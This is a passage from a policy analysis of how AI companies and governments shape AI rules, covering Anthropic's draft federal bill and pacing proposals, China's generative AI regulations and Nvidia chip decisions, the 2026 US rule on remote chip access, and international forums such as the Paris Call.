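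Other critics focused on the power to block a model. Before ordering a block, a court would have to consider how it might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law, because it would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Hashim still found some provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

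Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said lawmakers had wanted to see Anthropic's June proposals as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He defended court review as a protection against abuse but accepted that the bar for blocking a model must not be impractically high. He said the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to revise the section on state laws to leave states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators.

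Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that court review would be too slow for mistakes that can't be undone. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterward. He noted that the government had already done something like this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but without a formal process. He also worried that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

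The leaked draft makes the first step of the test unusually easy because it records exactly what Anthropic was willing to accept. The second step shows no effect on the law so far, since Congress hasn't passed the draft. The clearest change was in Anthropic's own position, after safety advocates objected. Those advocates have no frontier compute and much less money than Anthropic.

Anthropic's computing power may have helped get its draft read, since lawmakers had reason to want advice from a company with firsthand knowledge of frontier models. Anthropic has long argued that being among the leaders in AI gives it more influence over safety policy. The invitation to submit text is weak evidence for that argument, because nonprofits got their language into California bills without leading in AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration may explain the draft's tight limits on government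 power better than the company's commercial position does. Hashim and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was trying to protect itself from the government.

### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait.

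Amodei had earlier suggested controlling the overall pace by either limiting the compute used for research or blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers the second method because it rewards developers for making their models safer. It also places no direct limit on the chips a company can buy. This method would suit Anthropic, which has signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute, but it would also suit a regulator who thinks compute is a poor measure of danger.

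David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers with one family of models could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models businesses use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models.

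He is right that fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. He is also right that 10²⁵ FLOP is a low threshold, since a training run of that size costs about $6 million in compute at 2025 prices.

But Anthropic's June framework would exempt any company below both the revenue and research spending limits, however much compute it used for a model. Most startups would be exempt. The burden would fall hardest on medium-sized developers just above those limits, and on new ones that raise enough money to spend over $1 billion on research before they earn much. Sacks's argument would be much stronger if a final bill kept the compute threshold but dropped the company test. The bill's drafters would also need to specify whether a business that adapts another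 developer's large model has to count the compute used to train the original.

The waiting period is harder to explain as an attempt to keep rivals out, because it would delay the developers with the most capable models and might give companies further behind time to catch up. It could still help Anthropic if it slowed OpenAI or Google DeepMind more than Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that it would.

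In response to Sacks, VandeHei and Allen note that small models can also be dangerous, especially those that anyone can download and change. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, describes Sacks in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments and accuses him of steering policy to the industry's benefit. Neither his investments nor Amodei's position at Anthropic shows whether a particular rule would serve the public.

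Safety advocates received the November essay better than the October draft. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that states should be free to adopt stricter rules and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with regulations. Amodei's support for this liability counts against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company seeking protection would usually want compliance to shield it from liability. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice falls far short of what is needed.

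Frontier developers also disagree about who should enforce limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay on the same day that called for shared limits on AI capabilities. According to Parekh, it included no government role, waiting period or enforcement. Any law Congress passes in 2027 can be compared with both companies' positions. A mandatory waiting period enforced by an agency would be closer to Anthropic's request, while a voluntary agreement would be closer to OpenAI's.

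### Disputes with the federal government

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of a frontier developer failing to get the terms it wanted. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for companies that might serve a foreign adversary. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic could refuse the military's terms, but it had little leverage because the Pentagon could turn to another frontier developer.

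In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, which still stood in mid-November.

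The Federal Trade Commission has also used its legal powers to get information from developers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could change how it designs its models. The commission could do this without a new AI law or its own chips because its existing powers cover unfair and deceptive business practices. Those powers reduce the companies' information advantage, although investigators still need enough expertise to understand what they receive.

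The companies kept more control in a dispute over cryptography. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

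Anthropic and OpenAI had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on December 5, they said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. Their models had given them knowledge that mattered to national security, and the agency reportedly made a request, not an order. If the government turned that request into a binding rule, comparing the rule with the December statement would show how much of the companies' position it kept.

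## Tracing company influence on AI rules in China

Chinese companies do not have to publish lobbying reports, and officials often give them instructions in private. Outsiders can still learn a good deal from draft rules, lists of the organizations that write technical standards, and what companies try to buy.

### Who makes the rules

The Communist Party's leaders set priorities, and government agencies turn them into rules:

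| Body | Main role in AI rules |
|---|---|
| Party leadership | Sets priorities and can stop any proposal |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Drafts most rules for public AI services and registers models |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Runs industrial policy and oversees industry standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and weighs the cost of new rules |
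| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Writes the detailed tests that AI services should pass |
| Courts | Settle disputes that the rules leave open |
| Local governments | Subsidize and supervise AI companies in their area |

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) traces AI rules through four layers. An event creates a problem, and the views of Xi Jinping and the party limit the possible answers. Scholars, journalists and companies debate those answers, and agencies bargain over the text. Proposals often move back and forth between these layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed AI rules in detail, and could often trace their provisions to think tanks or academics.

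The CAC's main expertise is in controlling online content, so it relies on outsiders for much of the technical and legal work. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, reports that the CAC may consult over a hundred experts on a single rule and ask some of them to write parts of it. The CAC then sends the draft to its other bureaus, other agencies and the public. Agencies review it once more before the CAC publishes the final version.

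### Looking for influence without lobbying records

The four-step test for company influence needs different evidence in China:

| Step | Evidence in the United States | Substitute in China |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wanted | Letters to lawmakers, lobbying reports | Company research reports, public comments, attempted purchases |
| Whether the text changed | Draft and final versions | Draft and final versions, which the CAC usually publishes |
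| Other possible causes | Elections, accidents, other groups | The economy, scholars' proposals, which agencies signed |
| Whether others succeeded without compute | Nonprofits, other industries | Journalists, workers, companies with few chips |

In China, the lack of a known request from a company is weak evidence that it made none, because it may have asked in private. Public support for a policy is also hard to interpret, since a company may praise a rule it had no power to refuse. The most useful cases for tracing influence are those where a company and the government clearly wanted different things.

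### The 2023 rules on generative AI

On April 11, 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for AI services that generate text, images, sound or video. It took comments until May 10, approved a revised version on May 23 and published it with six other agencies on July 10. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the two versions:

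| Issue | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Coverage | Unclear for services that a company uses only internally | Exempts research and internal use |
| Illegal output | Prevent it from recurring within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
| User profiles | No profiling of users from what they type | No such ban |
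| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of the service | Suspension, with no fines set in these rules |

The change to the training data rule mattered most. A developer that trains on trillions of tokens from the web can't guarantee that all of them are accurate, so the draft set a standard that no large language model could meet. Dropping the fines mattered much less, because 100,000 yuan is only about $14,000. The final rules also encouraged the sharing of computing resources and wider access to public data, which would help developers that had too little of either.

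Company lobbying is one explanation for the looser text. Sun and Zeng think comments from Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk played a role. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for changes. But Chinese scholars asked for similar changes at roundtables and in published articles, so readers can't tell from the final text whose arguments persuaded the CAC.

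Economic weakness probably made officials more willing to listen. China's economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the draft rules alone, but the National Development and Reform Commission signed the final *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) second, ahead of five other agencies. The order of signatures is a rough guide to an agency's influence, so the economic planners had probably gained a larger say. The CAC approved the new text 13 days after comments closed, which suggests that it already knew the main objections and did not resist them for long.

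Companies do not seem to have needed large amounts of compute to be heard. Four of the six companies that Sun and Zeng name were best known for facial recognition, and Xiaomi for phones. A shortage of compute may have mattered more. The United States had restricted chip exports six months before the draft, and the Carnegie Endowment lists the threat to China's chip supply among the pressures that led Beijing to loosen its approach.

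### What companies can do

Companies have their most visible role in technical standards, which turn vague rules into numbers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) names 41 organizations that helped draft it, including 23 companies. The foreword to the agency's related *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) names 28 organizations, including 19 companies. TC260 was responsible for both standards.

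| Company | Places on the safety standard | Places on the training data standard |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1 | 2 |
| Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate | 1 | 1 |
| Baidu | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1 |
| China Mobile | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 |
| Tencent | 0 | 0 |
| ByteDance | 0 | 0 |

These counts could miss subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. Even so, whether a company appears on the lists doesn't closely match how much data or compute it holds. ByteDance and Tencent, which have two of the largest audiences in China, appear on neither list, while the much smaller DeepSeek appears on one.

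The lists also don't show who wrote each clause, so it helps to compare versions. According to Sheehan, a draft from October 2023 required a model to answer over 90% of sensitive questions acceptably. The 2025 standard still requires 90%, so having 23 companies among the drafters did not lower the threshold.

CSET noted that an earlier version of the standard required developers to assess the security of the supply chain behind their hardware. The 2025 version dropped this requirement. The change helps developers that use Nvidia's chips, because either the US or the Chinese government can cut off their supply. It may have deprived Huawei of an advantage, although Huawei was also among the drafters. No public record shows who asked for the change.

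Companies also sit on standards bodies under the industry ministry. Jiang and Cao report in *China to create and implement national standard for large language models* that in 2023 a standards institute under the ministry chose Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and the security company 360 to lead its work on language models. TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024) lists executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among the 41 members of a newer committee. Tencent therefore has some role in standards, even though it is absent from the two TC260 lists.

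Tencent is also the best documented case of a company changing the language of a Chinese AI rule. In May 2020 its research institute published a report arguing that the word "deepfake," meaning a realistic fake image or recording of a person, stigmatized a useful technology. The report proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that Sheehan found had never appeared in Chinese state media before then. Later that year the party's Central Committee called for rules on deepfakes, and in January 2022 the CAC used "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft rules.

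The adoption of Tencent's term may have hurt the company by broadening the rules. Tencent's report described many harmless uses of the technology, and the CAC's rules covered AI-generated text and image editing as well as fake videos. Sheehan couldn't establish how the term reached the drafters, or whether the CAC would have written such broad rules anyway. In this case, Tencent influenced the rules through a well-researched report, which any organization with capable policy staff could have written.

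People with neither computing power nor large companies behind them have also changed Chinese rules. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed drivers to run red lights to arrive on time. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98% of the market and had detailed data on every trip. A year later the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms required companies to protect workers whom software schedules. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article and public anger had led to this provision.

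Companies can also influence the rules less directly, through academics. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued in 2023 that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. She later helped to draft the 2025 safety standard. Her argument suited developers, but that doesn't show that a company was behind it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes another route for expert advice, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association began work in early 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes.

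Chinese developers have also made safety commitments. Zhipu AI signed the international pledges companies made in Seoul in 2024, although China's government did not join the statement other governments signed there (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, sixteen companies announced similar commitments within China. These commitments could become a model for later law, as American companies' safety policies did in California, but they could also reflect what officials already wanted. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese developers once had wide freedom to set their own policies on frontier safety but may now be more hesitant to depart from the party's unwritten expectations.

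### What the state can do to companies

The CAC's strongest routine power is registration, which has become something close to licensing. A company must register a public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Formally, it only has to file information, but Sheehan reports that officials began withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

Under the 2025 standard, which supports this process, the developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from calls to overthrow the state to copyright violations. The developer tries at least 1,000 of them on the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer.

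A large chip fleet gives a developer little advantage here, because four older chips can run 1,000 questions in a few hours. The registration rule also has no compute threshold, so it can cover a small company's chatbot but exempt a huge model that its developer uses only internally. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the standard, comes with a warning that fierce competition between developers may make the stricter parts hard to enforce.

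Many generative AI services have reached the public under the registration requirement. Companies registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards, puts the total at 401 by June 2025, which implies about 99 more in six months. These totals exclude services that the CAC delayed or rejected, so they don't measure how often it refuses registration.

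State shareholdings give officials access to some companies from the inside. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats, which gives the state much more access than a 1% stake normally would. In 2023, a fund connected to the CAC bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. These stakes appear to be mainly about online content, and there is no public evidence that state directors have used them to decide what chips a company buys or how it trains its models.

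Officials can also influence companies without owning shares. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screen investors before they meet the company's leaders and have told recruiters not to approach its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets.

The Chinese state can also use its computing centers to influence AI companies, mainly those with few chips of their own. State telecom companies and local governments can decide who uses their data centers and on what terms. In November 2025 Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips, so developers that depend on these centers must adapt their software. Alibaba and ByteDance can avoid such terms more easily because they have many chips of their own.

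### Who decides on Nvidia chips

Nvidia's chips are the best test of whether the government directs companies or companies direct the government, because the government and the largest developers have wanted different things. Even without lobbying records, the developers' orders show what they wanted. In September 2025, the CAC reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a chip designed for China. Beijing later held back the H200 as well.

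The developers have large audiences and are important to China's AI plans, but they could not veto the state's decisions on chips. They went without chips they wanted and could afford, which is strong evidence that the state directs their purchases.

The state may not have acted against all companies' wishes. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gained from the restrictions, so officials may have sided with one group of companies against another. But no public document shows Huawei asking for the restrictions, and Beijing had its own reason to impose them, since Washington could cut off Nvidia's chips at any time.

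In September 2026 the government appeared to soften its position. *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* (Liu) cites two people who said Beijing might let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip built for high-end professional computers. AI developers were struggling to get enough compute to run their chatbots and agents. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the industry ministry had approached ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies about the chip. The shortage may have given the companies some influence, but they still needed the government's permission to buy the chip.

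Beijing reportedly requires ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. This compromise keeps much of the home market for Chinese chipmakers while letting the two developers use better chips elsewhere, but it leaves them more exposed to American rules on remote access.

### Whether the state controls companies or depends on them

Many observers see China's AI companies as instruments of the state. ORCA's *DeepSeek R1 as China's AI Paradox* argues that Beijing quickly tightened its hold on DeepSeek to avoid another case like that of Alibaba founder Jack Ma. In 2020 Chinese authorities stopped the share sale of Ma's Ant Group days before it was due, and the next year fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The controls on DeepSeek's staff and the Nvidia restrictions are the best evidence for this view from 2025 and 2026.

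Others emphasize how much the state needs these companies for growth. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025, and local governments and state-owned companies rushed to use DeepSeek's models. In February 2025 Xi met private business leaders, including Ma. The government has also been slow to pass a general AI law that could burden developers. Scholars published a full draft in March 2024, but AGORA lists the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) as not enacted. The possible opening for Nvidia in September 2026 also fits this view.

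The Carnegie Endowment argues that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak or the economy slows. This explanation fits the crackdown on technology companies in 2020 to 2022 and the looser AI rules of 2023. But it gives no clear forecast for 2025, when DeepSeek's success raised confidence while the economy remained weak, so almost any policy since then could be made to fit it.

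The evidence suggests that the state's dependence on companies affects what it chooses to do, but companies must still obey because the state controls them. Officials softened the 2023 rules when they feared falling behind, but they could still keep developers from buying Nvidia's chips. Companies have had more success changing terms and technical requirements than reversing decisions that the leadership considers important.

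Beijing's future decisions on Nvidia's chips could show how far the balance between AI developers' needs and its industrial plan has moved. If it allows only the chips that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can't replace, it will still be following that plan. If it lets developers buy Nvidia's chips freely while Chinese chipmakers have suitable chips to sell, it will have put the developers' needs ahead of one of its main goals.

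## Judging who sets the rules between countries

A government can give orders to companies at home, but to influence a developer in another country, it must control something that developer lacks. For the United States, that is mainly chips. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, but American export controls still apply because they cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

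The simplest way to use this power is to refuse a sale. Refusal works best while the buyer has no good substitute, but it also gives the buyer a strong reason to develop one. The other country may also have something to withhold. In October 2025 China announced strict controls on rare earths, which are metals used in chipmaking equipment and many other products, then suspended most of the controls after Trump and Xi met later that month. The two governments have since extended their trade truce to January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

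Attaching conditions to chip sales gives a government influence over how the buyer uses the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided both companies met security and reporting requirements. Each allowance equals about 89,000 H100e, slightly more than the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site. G42 had already agreed to phase out Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024. This is good evidence of leverage, because G42 gave up an existing supplier.

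Renting chips gets around both methods, since the customer never takes delivery. To control rentals, a government has to make cloud companies identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule for American cloud companies in January 2024. In November 2026 it applied the idea to data centers abroad.

### The American rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to an overseas data center now needs a license if they know the center will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides on licenses case by case. Data centers must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

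The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100e

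A fleet of that size would have needed about five months to train DeepSeek's V3. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for small models and experiments without the data center needing a license. The threshold applies to a single data center or several linked ones, so a company could apparently also rent from unconnected sites. That would help more with serving users than with a large training run.

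Data centers that already provide more than this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products. The same chips could train a language model, so this exemption will be hard to enforce unless the operator knows what its customer is running.

The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter limits on chip sales against countries that tolerate evasion. A government in Southeast Asia therefore has a reason to police its data centers for Washington, even if its own law does not require them to turn away Chinese customers.

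Data centers in the United States are outside the rule, because renting out chips that stay in the country involves no export. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access comes from American sites. Most of that is ByteDance, which the center expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. At 2.5 H100e each, 60,000 chips come to 150,000 H100e. If that were the whole 13%, Chinese companies would be renting

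150,000 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 1.15 million H100e

This is close to the 1.03 million that ChinaTalk estimated for the end of 2025, but the range for ByteDance is so wide that the match is only weak evidence for either estimate. Some of ByteDance's American chips may serve TikTok's US business rather than ByteDance's AI developers.

The difference between renting chips and owning them matters a great deal to governments, because Washington can order a cloud company to end a rental but cannot switch off a chip in a Chinese data center. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, told a Senate committee on December 3 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, which is mostly right only for training a model. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States because American agencies can gather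 intelligence more easily inside it.

Congress has not yet closed the gap. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access, and Tang reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for chip sales to China. A House bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). John Moolenaar, one of the bill's two sponsors and chair of the House committee on China, praised the November rule as "an important step", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). His bill concerns the American cloud companies that the rule does not cover.

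### Hosting, owning and supplying

A country can have AI data centers on its territory without controlling the companies that run them or the chips inside. Researchers at the University of Oxford have studied control over the territory, the companies and the chips separately.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) records which AI chips the largest cloud companies offered and where. It sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to inference, and "Compute Deserts" with none. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) adds the nationality of the cloud company and of the chip designer.

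For the later work they went through the customer websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe. The New York Times published the main counts, which describe the end of 2024. About 32 countries hosted AI computing hubs, each of which can include several data centers. American companies ran 87 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, so American and Chinese companies together ran

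(87 + 39) ÷ 132 ≈ 95%

Most of the chips came from Nvidia.

These counts show which governments have hubs to regulate, but they measure computing power poorly because a small hub counts as much as a huge one. Chinese companies ran 30% of the hubs, but Epoch AI estimates that they owned only about 5% of the world's compute a year later. The counts also leave out many cloud companies, including Oracle and CoreWeave, and private sites such as Colossus 2, which no cloud website lists. Including them would probably raise the American share and could raise the number of host countries somewhat above 32.

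Hosting, owning and supplying can each bring in a different government. The cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance involves three:

| Relation | Who | Government | What that government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The site in Johor | Malaysia | Refuse permits or power, inspect the site, apply its own data laws |
| Owning | Oracle | United States | Order Oracle to drop a customer or hand over data |
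| Supplying | Nvidia | United States | Refuse licenses for more chips |
| Using | ByteDance | China | Limit the data ByteDance sends abroad, direct its purchases |

American companies are exempt from the new license requirement for chips sent to Malaysia if the seller reports the shipment. The exemption does not cover the separate requirement for serving Chinese companies, so Oracle would still need a license to supply ByteDance above the threshold.

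The overlap also affects allies. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order American cloud companies to hand over data they hold in other countries. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French public data without France's consent. A country that builds a data center for Microsoft gains jobs and some authority over the site, but it shares that authority with the American government.

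### What the 2026 forums agreed

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the broadest recent attempt to bring governments and AI companies into one agreement. About 50 people took part in the talks, in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting Paris Call of November 9, 2026, along with ten companies and four civil society groups, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list remains open to new signers.

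Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signers to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The text has no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA called it weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

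Neither the United States nor China signed, and Microsoft was the only one of the five hyperscalers that did. The other four, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, together owned about 10.7 million of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than half of all AI compute. Participation was better among frontier developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, used 48% of the compute that the five American developers had. But they gave up little by signing, because both had already published safety policies and the text doesn't limit the chips they buy or the models they train.

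The United Nations has nearly universal membership but even less power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel summarizes research and may not prescribe policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Five months earlier, a White House official had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

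On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He cannot impose a framework, and a treaty would bind only the countries that ratify it, so the country with the most computing power could decline to join.

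In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to share AI more widely, especially with developing countries. Wider sharing would appeal to the many countries that host no AI data centers, and it would suit China, which has strong open-weight models to share but too few chips. The proposal did not commit China to any limit on its own developers.

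The talks that include both of the largest holders of data and computing power have been bilateral. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, but they reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI.

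Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the AI dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Bessent's statement is therefore weak evidence that the two countries share a rule on military AI.

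| Forum | United States | China | Binding terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | Voted against the panel's members | Takes part | None for developers |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a sponsor | Proposed it | None in the 2025 proposal |
| US-China dialogue | Takes part | Takes part | None published |

Neither government has publicly agreed to give up any computing power in these talks. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi. Unless the unpublished discussions went further, the only binding international rules on computing power in 2026 came from U.S. export law.

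### Options for countries with few chips

Some governments are pooling money to build their own capacity. In 2025 the European Commission planned up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At 2.5 H100e per chip, all five would have

5 × 100,000 × 2.5 = 1.25 million H100e

Colossus 2 alone already has 1.475 million. Pooled compute could still be very useful for researchers and for testing models, since a European regulator could check a company's results without asking that company for chips. It would do less to make Europe independent, because Europe would probably buy the chips from Nvidia under American export law.

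A government has more influence over the biggest developers when it controls access to a large market. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they train them, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. Google and Amazon both signed the EU's code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply, but neither signed the Paris Call. This may be because the code is tied to an enforceable law, though other differences between the two texts may also have mattered. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the law if it offers general-purpose models in the EU.

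The EU can influence foreign companies through its rules only while selling in its market is worth the cost of complying. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation. The United States can also retaliate, and Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. A small country acting alone could offer companies far fewer customers than the EU, which has 450 million consumers.

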